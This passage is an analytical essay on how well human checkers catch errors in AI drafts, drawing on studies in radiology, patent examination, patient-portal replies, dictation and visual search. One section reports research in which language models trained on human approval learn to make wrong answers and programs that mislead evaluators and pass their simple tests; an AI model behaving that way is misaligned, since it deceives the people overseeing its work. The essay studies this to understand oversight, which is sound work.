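The effect looks much smaller in routine work. *Computed tomographic colonography*, a study of CT scans of the bowel at two centres, compared radiologists by the average time they spent on scans they called normal. Using only normal scans avoids the problem with the Cisco figures, where finding a defect took time. Slower radiologists found more polyps, but each 16% increase in time was associated with only about 1% more detection. At that rate, doubling the time would add about 5%. The radiologists chose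 their own speeds, so other differences between them may have hidden or exaggerated the effect. They also averaged 30.5 minutes on a normal scan, which may already be on the flat part of the curve.

AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* reports a comparison that found no effect. CT scans with a discrepancy in the report took 25.8 minutes on average, and control scans took 25.0. This is weak evidence against the first premise, because the samples were small and radiologists may have given harder scans more time. A difficult scan that needs forty minutes and gets twenty-five has been rushed, even if an easy scan also gets twenty-five.

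### Patents and the missing reason to refuse

Patent examination is a better match for lookup errors. An application for something already known may contain no sign of the problem, so the examiner has to find the earlier publication. The default is also acceptance, much as it is for an AI draft. Frakes and Wasserman explain that the patent office presumes an application valid when it arrives, so an examiner who runs out of time may grant a patent that fails the legal standard.

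In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman followed individual US examiners as they were promoted. Each promotion cuts the time allotted per application by 10 to 15%, and examiners at the top grade get about half as much time as those at the bottom. After promotion, examiners scrutinised applications less and granted more of them. According to IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out 'Bad Patents'* (2019), the data covered 1.4 million applications, and examiners at grade 14 had a 29% higher grant rate than those at grade 7.

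Following the same examiners removes fixed differences between lenient and strict ones. Frakes and Wasserman also found that the additional patents were of below-average quality, as one would expect if examiners were missing reasons to refuse. This makes it less likely that promoted examiners granted more because experience helped them recognise sound applications sooner.

Grant rates don't measure how often examiners miss invalid applications, because nobody has an independent record of which applications deserved a patent. According to IPWatchdog, Frakes and Wasserman argue that doubling examination time would lower the overall grant rate by 19 percentage points. If all those extra refusals were correct, examiners now pass at least 19 invalid applications in every hundred they receive. But the 19-point drop is a projection, and some of the extra refusals could be mistakes.

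So faster checking probably finds fewer errors, even when the errors look right. But a speed limit for examiners would be useless for radiologists, and vice versa. Examiners spend an average of 19 hours on an application, more than a hundred times as long as Sokolovskaya's radiologists spent on a scan.

### Output trained to win approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested people on AI output whose errors were rarely obvious. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a model to produce outputs people would approve, usually with a program that imitates their judgements. Developers have long since replaced the small models used in the study, so the exact percentages don't describe current models. The experiment is still useful because people judged output from before and after this training under the same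 time limit.

In the reading task, 35 evaluators, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide which of two answers about a passage was correct. They saw the passage, both answers and the model's argument for one of them. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words. Reading one in full at 250 words a minute would take about 15 minutes, five times the limit. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write tests and run it.

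Wen and colleagues had reference answers for every item, so they could count how often evaluators approved a wrong one:

| Task | Wrong outputs approved before training | After training | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward based on similar judgements | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 points |
| Reading, reward based on general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 points |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 points |

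The paper's abstract gives the first and last increases as 24.1% and 18.3%, but these figures are percentage points. In relative terms, false approvals rose by about 60% in both cases.

Less effort doesn't explain the result. Evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after the model was trained. On programming, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's output (558 seconds instead of 540) and wrote slightly more tests. A general willingness to approve answers doesn't explain it well either. In the reading task with the 24-point rise, the overall approval rate rose by only 6 points while accuracy hardly changed, so evaluators had probably become less willing to approve correct answers.

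The programming task shows how the errors became harder to find. In a pilot, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. To imitate this checking, Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. Before this training, the model's wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, but afterwards they could pass all three to five of the evaluator's tests. The trained model's programs were also less readable, so evaluators relied more on tests and less on following the logic.

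The reward caused this, not simply the fact that a machine wrote the text. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for actual correctness instead, the models' wrong outputs misled people far less often. An office therefore can't assume that all AI drafts are equally deceptive, or that a κ measured on one model will hold for the next.

Wen and colleagues used one time limit per task, so their experiment can't show whether training increased κ or lowered the ceiling A. In the first row of the table, evaluators rejected 59% of wrong answers before training and 35% after. Assuming no start-up time, if the ceiling had stayed at 1, κ would have risen from 3.4 minutes to 7.0, and evaluators with twelve minutes would find 82% of the errors. If κ had stayed at 3.4 minutes and the ceiling had fallen from 1 to 0.59, they would find only 57%. The office would want to give its checkers more time in the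 first case and a different method in the second. The experiment also counted an evaluator with 50% confidence as rejecting the output, so some of these rejections only expressed doubt.

### Draft replies to patients

Some health systems use AI to draft doctors' replies to messages that patients send through online portals. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* summarises a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues. Twenty primary care physicians reviewed 18 AI drafts, four of which contained errors. Each error was missed by at least 13 of the 20. On average, a physician missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one dealt with all four.

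Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the four errors. One was a typo in a drug name and another was outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. In the other two, the draft missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug. A doctor could spot the typo by reading the draft, and the outdated advice by looking up the current advice. The last two drafts left out an urgent warning, which the doctor could notice only by working out from the patient's message what the reply should have contained.

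The typo got past at least 13 physicians, and according to Epocrates, a medical reference service, no error got past more than 15. If the kind of error determined detection, the typo should have been much easier to find than the others. With so few physicians, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference, but the result still counts against the idea that only errors without surface cues are hard to find in AI drafts. A checker who skims will miss typos too. The fourth premise covers how closely people choose to look.

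Of the 20 physicians, between 35% and 45% sent each faulty draft without edits, and at least 65% missed the error in it. So at least four physicians edited each faulty draft but left the error in. An office that took an edit as proof of a careful check would have counted those edited drafts as safe.

The physicians in the simulation had no human-written drafts to review for comparison, so it doesn't show that AI errors are harder to find than human ones. We also can't draw conclusions about speed from a miss rate of two-thirds without knowing how many minutes the physicians spent on each reply.

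Research from 2026 gives figures for editing time but no matching detection rates. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 portal conversations, which found that doctors may spend longer editing AI drafts than they would spend writing replies themselves. That finding doesn't show how many errors the editing removes. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026) reviews 57 studies of AI-assisted medical records and reports that clinicians in simulations took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft note. The review's error rates come from other studies, so they can't be plotted against that editing time.

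The error rates show how much omissions matter. O'Kane and colleagues cite reports of invented content in 1.47% of the sentences in AI notes, and of omissions affecting 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts. Reviewers classed 44% of the inventions and 16.7% of the omissions as major. If a consultation of 100 sentences produces a note of 20, the note would have about 0.13 major inventions and 0.58 major omissions. Major omissions, which leave no trace in the note, would then be more than four times as common as major inventions. Omissions aren't peculiar to AI, though. In a direct comparison that O'Kane and colleagues cite, AI omitted less than clinicians did and invented more.

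### What earlier checks leave behind

A person is often the last in a series of checks. In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, Spinellis (2026) points out that a programmer may first see an AI-written change after it has passed automated tests. Spinellis also argues that human programmers make mistakes for many reasons, such as slips or misunderstandings, and that a reviewer who thinks differently may notice them, whereas faulty AI code is more likely to look correct. No measurements support this argument, but the effect of the earlier tests is easy to work out.

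Suppose the benefits office runs its 400 errors through a spell-checker, which removes all 100 visible errors, and then through an automated reviewer, which removes half the contradictions. At five minutes per draft, the referee used to find 162 of the 400 errors, or 40%. Working just as carefully, the referee now finds 38 of the remaining 250, or 15%.

The office is still better off, because 212 errors get through instead of 238. But the referee now catches fewer than a quarter as many errors in five minutes as before. An office that had measured 40% before it bought the software would greatly overestimate what the human check adds.

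Automation doesn't always have this effect. If the automated reviewer looked up every citation and removed the 100 lookup errors instead, the referee would still find 162 of the remaining 300 errors, so detection would rise to 54%. The remaining errors become harder for the human to find only when the software removes the ones the human would have found. Automated tests often remove such errors, because they catch crashes and failures on ordinary input, which a reviewer would also notice. The training in Wen and colleagues' programming task had a similar effect, because it rewarded programs for passing the same sort of simple tests that the evaluators wrote.

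### Dictated notes and invented citations

The best evidence that people can correct errors in machine-written text comes from medical dictation. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software and Professional Transcriptionists* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) reports that 63.6% of speech-recognition notes had at least one clinically significant error, meaning one that could plausibly affect a patient's care, compared with 7.8% after human review. O'Kane and colleagues credit human review with the reduction.

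Zhou and colleagues examined 217 notes that doctors had dictated in 2016. Software turned the speech into text, a professional transcriptionist edited it, and the doctor reviewed and signed it. The research team replayed each recording at different speeds and consulted medical records to make a reference transcript, then counted the errors left at every stage:

| | Software output | After the transcriptionist | After the doctor |
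|---|---|---|---|
| All errors | 8,161 | 461 | 328 |
| Nonsense in place of the right words | 574 | 31 | 12 |
| Missing words | 2,829 | 174 | 133 |
| Clinically significant errors | 468 | 41 | 21 |
| Notes with a clinically significant error | 138 | 32 | 17 |

Transcriptionists removed 94% of all errors, and the doctors removed 29% of the rest. Transcriptionists also cleared 106 of the 121 notes from which all clinically significant errors were removed. The errors they left were more serious on average, as expected from selection. The share involving clinical information rose from 15.8% to 26.9% after the transcriptionists' edits.

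The two groups differed most on missing words. Transcriptionists fixed 95% of the nonsense and 94% of the missing words. The doctors fixed 61% of the remaining nonsense but only 24% of the remaining missing words. The groups probably differed because transcriptionists worked from the recording, where a missing word is easy to hear, while the doctors mostly read the page. In one note, a doctor dictated a prescription for oxycodone, an opioid, to be taken as needed. The software dropped "as needed", and neither the transcriptionist nor the doctor put it back.

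These results show that human checking can work very well on machine output, but they don't give a checking speed. Zhou and colleagues' "physician review time", which averaged more than four days, runs from the note's return to its signing, so it includes the time the note spent waiting. Dictation is also easier to check than a generated ruling, because a recording settles what the doctor said. A referee can check the facts in a draft against the hearing transcript, but no recording settles whether the draft applies the right law.

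An invented citation also looks right on the page, though a search for its title can expose it in seconds. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites a finding that about one in twenty papers accepted in 2025 by two computer science conferences, NeurIPS and USENIX Security, had at least two references that were probably invented. This shows that an error can be quick to expose and still get past expert peer reviewers, but it doesn't give their miss rate, because nobody knows how many such papers they rejected.

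Suppose a paper has 40 references, two of them invented, and each takes 30 seconds to look up. A reviewer who checks ten at random spends five minutes and has a 44% chance of finding at least one of the two. Ten minutes raises the chance to 76%, and twenty minutes covers the whole list. A reviewer who spends the same twenty minutes reading the list without looking up any references could find neither.

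The second premise therefore fails for lookup errors if the checker only reads the output, and time per item predicts little unless the office also knows which sources its checkers open. A program can also search for the cited titles. If an office installs one, the errors left for its checkers will be real papers cited for claims they don't support, and the checkers will have to read the papers to find them.

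## Rare errors and the checker who expects none

The third premise is that a referee who sees a wrong draft once a day is as likely to notice the error as one who sees one every hour. Psychologists have spent two decades testing the equivalent claim about pictures and have usually found it false.

### The same target, less often

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people look for a tool among overlapping, see-through photographs of other objects. People missed 7% of the tools when half the displays contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. False alarms were almost nonexistent, at 0.03%. Applied to 1,000 displays, the miss rates give these totals:

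| Displays with a tool | Tools present | Missed | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 35 | 465 |
| 10% | 100 | 16 | 84 |
| 1% | 10 | 3 | 7 |

When tools are rarer, fewer are missed in total, so an office whose AI starts making fewer errors is still better off. But the human check contributes less than the office would expect. Between the second row and the third, tools become ten times rarer and the number found falls twelvefold. As a rough rule from these three points, each tenfold drop in frequency adds 13 or 14 percentage points to the miss rate.

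Experience doesn't remove the effect. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a single session. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in daily practice than in the session. The cancers were the same, so their difficulty can't explain the gap. However, radiologists who know they are in an experiment may also read more carefully. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, found that trained screeners miss rare targets too.

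The effect doesn't always appear. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports no rise in misses for rarer lesions, even among novices, and suggests that the task may have been too easy to reveal one. If nearly everyone sees a lesion at once, its rarity can have little effect on the number of misses.

### Stopping sooner and demanding more

Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, concluded that rarity makes people give up sooner when they have found nothing, and makes them demand more evidence before they call something a target. Target frequency did not change their sensitivity (d′) or how long they took to report a target that was there.

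The two changes affect the detection curve differently. Take a referee with a κ of five minutes, a ceiling of 1 and no start-up time, who finds 63% of errors in five minutes. If the referee comes to expect sound drafts and stops after three minutes, detection falls to 45%. The curve is unchanged, so an office that recorded the three minutes would correctly predict the 45%.

Now suppose the referee uses all five minutes but dismisses one in five of the errors they come across, because the passage looks odd but probably fine. If they never reconsider a dismissed passage, the ceiling drops from 1 to 0.8, detection falls to 51%, and extra time can't recover the loss. If they judge the passage afresh each time they return to it, κ rises from 5 to 6.25 minutes instead. Detection at five minutes is then 55%, and a longer check would eventually find everything. A referee who stops at three minutes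 and permanently dismisses one error in five finds only 36%.

A rule that every draft must get its five minutes could therefore undo only the first change, early stopping. Eye-tracking suggests that this change matters, because many misses of rare targets happen when the searcher never looks at the target, according to *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* disputes early stopping as the explanation for misses in moving displays, but an AI draft does not move, so that objection may not apply.

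### Misses that people can take back

Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, suspected that many of these misses were slips of the finger. Someone who has pressed "absent" fifty times in a row may press it again an instant before noticing the tool. To test this, they gave ten people a key that reversed the previous answer and compared them with ten who had no such key. Everyone searched 1,400 displays for tools, with no time limit.

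| Displays with a tool | Missed, no correction key | Missed, before corrections | Missed, after corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

When tools were rarest, people with the correction key corrected well over half of their misses without being told they were wrong. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that frequency doesn't affect the error rate when people can correct themselves. That goes further than their data, because the corrected miss rate was still two and a half times as high for rare tools as for common ones. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but with ten people shown twenty rare tools each, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

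As tools became rarer, the group without the key missed more of them but also raised fewer false alarms. Its false alarm rate fell from 0.70% to 0.22% and then 0.06%. Together with the miss rates, these figures give a d′ of about 3.7 at all three frequencies, so people became more reluctant to report a tool but no worse at telling tools from other objects. The calculation is rough because the three false alarm rates are based on about seven, four and six keypresses.

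Later work has limited the slip explanation to some fast tasks. Fleck and Mitroff themselves discuss an experiment in which people received "speeding tickets" for answering too fast and still missed many rare targets. They suggested that people might have waited before starting to search. The same could happen in an office with a minimum checking time, because a referee can leave a draft open for five minutes without reading it the whole time. The eye-tracking results are harder to reconcile with slips, since someone who never looked at a target wouldn't know to correct their answer. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* accepts hasty responses as the cause in some circumstances, while *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, published in January 2026, still describes the effect as stubborn.

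Fleck and Mitroff also doubted that slips explain misses in radiology, where a reader spends 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray instead of under three. They cited a large 2003 study in which the frequency of abnormalities had no significant effect on radiologists' accuracy. Evans and colleagues' later results from a working clinic suggest that frequency does matter. A referee who spends minutes on a ruling works more like a radiologist than like someone pressing keys, so letting referees reopen a draft they have just signed would be easy but would probably catch few errors.

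### When a second opinion makes things worse

An obvious remedy is to have several people check each item. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, using labels that people produce for training AI systems. Participants judged whether each picture of a white blood cell showed a blast, a type of cancerous cell. Specialists had already labelled all the pictures, so the researchers could count every miss.

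They first reanalysed two experiments with students. In one, 39 students saw sets of pictures in which 25%, 50% or 75% showed blasts. In the other, 57 students saw sets with 50% and then, depending on their group, 10% or 90%. When blasts were rarer, students missed a larger share of them and raised fewer false alarms. When 10% of the pictures showed blasts, the average student missed 51.1% of them.

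Epping and colleagues then drew seven students' answers to each picture at random and took the majority view. This lowered the miss rate at every frequency except 10%, where it raised it. If each person misses a share m of blasts independently, a majority of three misses m²(3 − 2m), which is smaller than m only when m is below one half:

| Missed by one person | By a majority of three | By a majority of seven |
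|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 3% |
| 51.1% | 51.6% | 52.4% |
| 60% | 65% | 71% |

The loss at 51.1% is small, but an office that pays for seven checkers expects a large gain. The problem is majority voting, not the number of checkers. Panko's spreadsheet groups did better than individuals because they kept any error that one member had found. If seven independent checkers each miss 51.1% of errors and any one of them can flag a draft, they jointly miss less than 1%. This rule also increases false alarms. If each checker wrongly flags 5% of sound drafts, the seven together flag 30% of them.

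Epping and colleagues tried other remedies in a field experiment with 290 users of DiagnosUs, an app on which people compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. Two-thirds of the pictures were ordinary work, of which 20% showed blasts. The rest were test pictures, and users learned the right answer after each one. Blasts appeared in 20% of the test pictures for some users and 50% for others. Some users answered yes or no, while others gave a probability. Nobody had a time limit.

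When 20% of the test pictures showed blasts, individual users missed about 35 to 40% of the blasts in the ordinary work. Users who saw blasts in 50% of the test pictures missed fewer but raised more false alarms, although everyone's ordinary work was the same. Frequent errors among test items can therefore make people more suspicious of all the other items. Whether adding them is worthwhile depends on how common errors are in the ordinary work. If 1,000 drafts contain ten errors, raising the false alarm rate by five percentage points would flag about 50 more sound drafts to catch at most ten more errors.

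Asking for probabilities also helped. In the 20% condition, nine pooled yes-or-no answers missed 28% of blasts, and nine averaged probabilities missed far fewer. A 50% cutoff still discarded useful information in the averages. In one example from the experiment, roughly three-quarters of the pictures that the group rated 29% to 43% likely to be blasts were blasts.

The last remedy corrects this underestimate. It replaces each probability p with a new one, f, using

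ln(f/(1 − f)) = α ln(p/(1 − p)) + β,

where α and β come from the test pictures. With α = 1 and β = 1, for example, a rating of 35% becomes 59% and the picture counts as a blast. Correcting each person's ratings separately made individuals worse, with misses near 60%. Correcting the group's averages as well brought the group's misses down to about 9%, with false alarms at about 3%. An office could copy this method only if it had a supply of drafts whose errors it already knew, which is a problem for the fifth premise.

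Other attempts to help people find rare targets have mostly failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists seven changes that Wolfe's group tried, including having two people search together and forcing slower answers. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also increased false alarms.

### What the checker knows about the error rate

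Most referees would never learn which errors they had missed, and without feedback the effect of rarity can reverse. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, showed people dots ranging from blue to purple and asked whether each was blue. Half of the first 200 dots came from the blue side of the range; then, without warning, the share fell to 10%. People who learned after each answer whether they were right became stricter and called fewer ambiguous dots blue. Without feedback, the same people became more lenient and called more of them blue. Sensitivity hardly changed in either case.

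Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, extended this to search. With feedback, 106 people looking for a T among Ls missed more Ts and gave up sooner when 20% of displays had one than when 80% did. Another 98 people, who got no feedback, showed no reliable change in misses or search time but raised more false alarms when Ts were rarer.

Fleck and Mitroff gave no feedback, and the student experiments that Epping and colleagues reanalysed gave none after practice, yet people in both missed far more rare targets than common ones. The scarcity of feedback on AI drafts therefore may not support the third premise. In both cases the experimenters had told people how often targets would appear, but Lyu and colleagues had not. Plausibly, people become stricter when they know that targets are rare, whether they learn it from feedback or from an announcement.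 None of these experiments compared announcements directly, so this is an inference.

If it is right, an office may lower detection just by telling its referees that the tool is correct 99% of the time. Strictness can also outlast the feedback that caused it. In a second experiment, with shapes instead of colours, Lyu and colleagues found that people who had the feedback session first did not become more lenient when the feedback stopped. A referee who trains on marked examples that are nearly all sound might carry the same reluctance to flag errors into live work.

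### How rare are errors in AI output?

Whether errors are rare depends first on whether one counts claims or reports. Suppose an AI system writes reports with 40 factual claims each, and 1% of the claims are wrong. If errors are independent, the chance that a report has none is 0.99⁴⁰, or 67%, so about a third of the reports contain at least one error. Errors are often not independent, because one misread document can make several claims wrong. If the same number of errors always came in groups of four, only one report in ten would contain any.

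A checker therefore encounters an error in one of every hundred decisions when judging individual claims, but in one of every three when judging whole reports. The visual-search experiments can't show which of these frequencies determines how suspicious a checker is, because participants made only one decision per display.

How often a particular kind of error occurs may also matter. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players search luggage for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of the ultra-rare items may have been harder to recognise. Still, a checker who catches wrong dates every day could miss the one draft a year that relies on a repealed statute, however common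 errors are overall.

For current error rates, Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, ran six kinds of document work from regulated financial firms through four AI models. The experiment used three set-ups, from a plain request to one in which the model checked its own answer, and repeated each run three times. It scored 5,093 separate pieces of output, such as a single extracted fee or a single cited claim:

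| Task | Share of items wrong |
|---|---|
| Extracting fixed fields from fund terms | 0% |
| Screening names against a reference list | 1.7% |
| Summarising a filing, with a source for each claim | 3.6% |
| Putting a client in the right regulatory category | 11.1% |
| Comparing fees and terms across four filings | 11.9% |
| Reconciling a balance with a log of transactions | 20.1% |

So errors are very rare in some office work and common in other work, and the choice of model matters just as much. On reconciliation, the two closed models got 1.4% and 2.8% of items wrong, while the two open-weight models got 8.3% and 68.1% wrong. Across all six tasks, the four models' error rates ranged from 3.1% to 7.3%. Ahuja identifies the models only by type, so an office can't look up the error rate of the one it uses.

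Error rates in real work are probably higher. The documents in four of the tasks were synthetic and cleaner than the ones firms handle. The summaries and comparisons used real filings, but Ahuja scored only whether the cited passage or number appeared in the filing, so a claim that misread a real passage would count as correct. Even at an error rate of 3.6%, a summary with 40 claims would have a 77% chance of containing at least one error, again assuming that errors are independent.

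An office can also change the error rate its checkers meet by choosing which items they see. When Ahuja made the models cite sources and state their confidence, 5.2% of items were wrong. A reviewer who started with the least confident items had to check about 49% of the output before the remaining errors amounted to no more than 1% of all items. In 1,000 items, that means 52 errors and 488 checks. If between none and ten of the errors are in the unchecked items, 9 to 11% of the items the reviewer sees are wrong, about twice the original rate. By the rough rule from Wolfe and colleagues' displays, doubling the frequency would cut the miss rate by about four percentage points, a modest gain in addition to halving the work.

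The method depends on models being less confident when they are wrong. It kept the remaining errors within the limit in 17 of 20 cases. But on summaries, the probability that a correct item had a higher stated confidence than a wrong one was only 0.52, and chance would give 0.5. Sorting summaries by confidence would therefore barely change the error rate among those the checkers read, and many errors would go unread.

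### From pictures to drafts

Nearly all the evidence that rarity lowers detection comes from studies of images and brief judgements. Few experiments vary the error rate in long AI-written text, where there are reasons to expect a different effect. A draft can contain several errors, so finding one may make the checker suspicious of the rest or satisfied that the job is done. Rarity also can't much lower detection of errors that can only be found by consulting a source if the checker never opens it.

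The physicians who reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients missed many errors even though 22% of their drafts were faulty, so rarity can hardly explain the misses. If rarity does affect this kind of work, physicians who see one faulty draft in a hundred would miss an even larger share of the errors.

The closest evidence on AI output concerns how recently people saw an error, not how often errors occur over the long run. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied people supervising an AI agent whose work sometimes contained hidden defects. People resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after an obvious failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are small, and the paper calls the evidence suggestive. But a referee whose tool is right 99 times in 100 would almost always be checking a draft that follows a correct one.

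## Checkers who decide how closely to look

An office can decide how many drafts a referee must check in an hour, but the referee decides what to do during each check. The fourth premise is that people look as closely at AI output as earlier inspectors and reviewers looked at their material. They might look less closely because they expect few errors, trust the tool or have a long queue, or more closely because they distrust the tool.

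### Minutes on the clock and minutes of checking

The t in the model counts minutes of checking, whereas an office's records usually show the time between opening a draft and signing it. Let u be the share of the recorded time that a referee spends testing what the draft claims. With no start-up time, detection after t recorded minutes is

p(t) = A(1 − e^(−ut/κ)).

If u is constant, inattention only stretches the curve. A referee with a κ of five minutes who pays attention half the time has the same curve as a fully attentive one with a κ of ten minutes. An office could measure the longer κ under ordinary working conditions and use it to make predictions without knowing u.

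A bigger problem arises when u depends on how much time is available. Suppose a referee reads attentively for four minutes, feels satisfied and answers email until the next draft is due. Detection is 55% whether the draft stays open for five minutes or twenty. On a graph of detection against recorded time, this looks the same as a ceiling of 55%. An office that mistook it for a ceiling might send the referee on a course in benefit law, when the referee would have found the errors by reading for longer.

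Schlegel and Beneke's students had a second or less per display and nothing else to do, so their u was probably close to 1. A curve measured this way shows how much people can find in a given time, but how much they find at work also depends on when they choose to stop.

### How belief sets the checking time

Suppose a referee keeps reading until the chance of finding an error in the next minute seems to be less than 1 in 200. If the referee believes that a share b of drafts contain an error, that chance after t minutes is about (b/κ)e^(−t/κ). With κ at five minutes, a ceiling of 1 and no start-up time, the referee stops at t = 5 ln(b/0.025) and finds a share 1 − 0.025/b of the errors:

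| Believed error rate | Minutes spent | Errors found |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10.4 | 88% |
| 10% | 6.9 | 75% |
| 5% | 3.5 | 50% |
| 2.5% or less | 0 | 0% |

The calculation uses the error rate the referee expects, not the true one. If 10% of drafts are wrong, a referee who believes the figure is 5% misses twice as many errors as a colleague who knows the true rate. People don't do this calculation explicitly, but anyone who checks less when they expect fewer errors will behave roughly like this.

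A quota limits how long people can spend on each draft, but they can stop sooner. At twelve drafts an hour, the referee who expects a 10% error rate has to stop at five minutes and finds 63% of errors. The referee who expects 5% chooses to stop at three and a half minutes and finds 50%. If the office relaxes the quota to six drafts an hour, neither referee uses the full ten minutes, so the first finds 75% of errors and the second still finds 50%. An experiment that made both referees look for the full time would have measured 63% at the faster pace and 86% at the slower one, and overestimated what the office gains by slowing down.

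### What an AI label does to attention

*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) used an eye tracker to test whether people inspect code differently when they believe an AI wrote it. In the study, 32 software practitioners from 20 organisations reviewed four pull requests (proposed code changes that a colleague must approve). Each contained about 77 lines of Python, and participants had up to ten minutes to review it. In two of the four, comments labelled certain passages as AI-generated and gave the supposed prompt. People had in fact written all the code, before October 2021. The labels rotated between participants, so the same passage appeared with a label for some and without one for others.

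Participants looked longer at code with the label. On a 25-line passage, the label added about 15 seconds, or 60%. On a six-line passage with nested conditions, it added about 5 seconds to the usual 15, and on very short passages it made no meaningful difference. The length of the eye's jumps from one point to the next hardly changed. Khojah and colleagues treat shorter jumps as a sign of closer reading, so they conclude that participants spent more time on the labelled code without being more thorough.

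That may undervalue the extra time. In Koopman's model of search, someone who reads a passage twice with jumps of the same length takes twice as many glimpses, so they should find more. If participants found half the faults in the long passage in 25 seconds, 40 equally productive seconds would find 67%. But if they spent the extra 15 seconds wondering about the label, they would still find half. The experiment cannot distinguish these cases because Khojah and colleagues did not score whether anyone found the faults planted in the files. They also told participants beforehand that nobody would assess their performance.

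Fourteen participants said they used the prompt, some as a specification to compare with the code and others as an explanation of what the code did. Comparing code with a specification can expose errors that reading the code alone would not, so part of the extra time may have come from the prompt and not from distrust of AI. An office that labels its drafts as AI-written without showing the prompts might see a smaller effect.

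The label also changed what some people looked for. Twelve of the 32 said they judged AI code by different criteria. Those who trusted AI more expected sound logic and looked for untidy code, while those who trusted it less checked the logic. Checking for tidiness does little to reveal a wrong formula, so how much five minutes of checking helps can depend on the kind of error.

A much larger experiment, reported in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026), found that a note disclosing AI use had no detectable effect on ratings of the code or its author, or on the number of comments. In the experiment, 447 Microsoft engineers each reviewed four pieces of code. Each piece came with a randomly assigned note saying whether the author had used AI and whether the author was a junior or a very senior engineer.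 The result may not apply to people who are less used to AI, because 97.8% of the engineers used it to write code themselves. Some participants may also have missed the note.

Engineers rated the same code as worse when the seniority note said a junior had written it. They left about as many comments either way, so a belief about the author can change a reviewer's rating without visibly changing the effort behind it. Three of the four pieces of code contained planted bugs, but Butler and colleagues do not list finding them as an outcome. At first, some participants left no comments even on code with planted bugs, and the researchers then required at least one comment.

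*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) summarises the experiment that comes closest to measuring detection. Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers whether to accept a proposed code revision, which was sometimes wrong and was labelled as written by a human or an AI. The label had no statistically supported effect, but developers accepted more of the wrong revisions when the code was more complex. In the eye-tracking experiment, the AI label added the most time when the code was complex. Looking longer at complex code may therefore not make up for its errors being harder to find.

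In surveys, developers say they are stricter with AI-written changes. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners, 61.1% of whom reported needing more evidence before approving an AI-written change. If they still had doubts, 19.4% would block a human-written change and 43.9% would block an AI-written one. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports a similar reluctance even for changes that had passed automated tests. For changes meant to tidy code without altering what it does, 146 respondents were less willing to accept the AI version without further explanation, and 21 were more willing. The question about AI always came second, which may have exaggerated the difference.

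These studies give little reason to think that the label "written by AI" makes programmers careless. If anything, it makes them look longer. But the participants knew that researchers were watching or asking, and they had a handful of items to review rather than a queue that refilled every day.

### When the answer is already there

Besides any label, an AI draft gives the checker an answer before they have formed their own. The best-known evidence that this matters comes from radiology. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assign mammograms to standard categories of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category 79.7% of the time, and very experienced ones 82.3%. When it was wrong, the figures were 19.8% and 45.5%.

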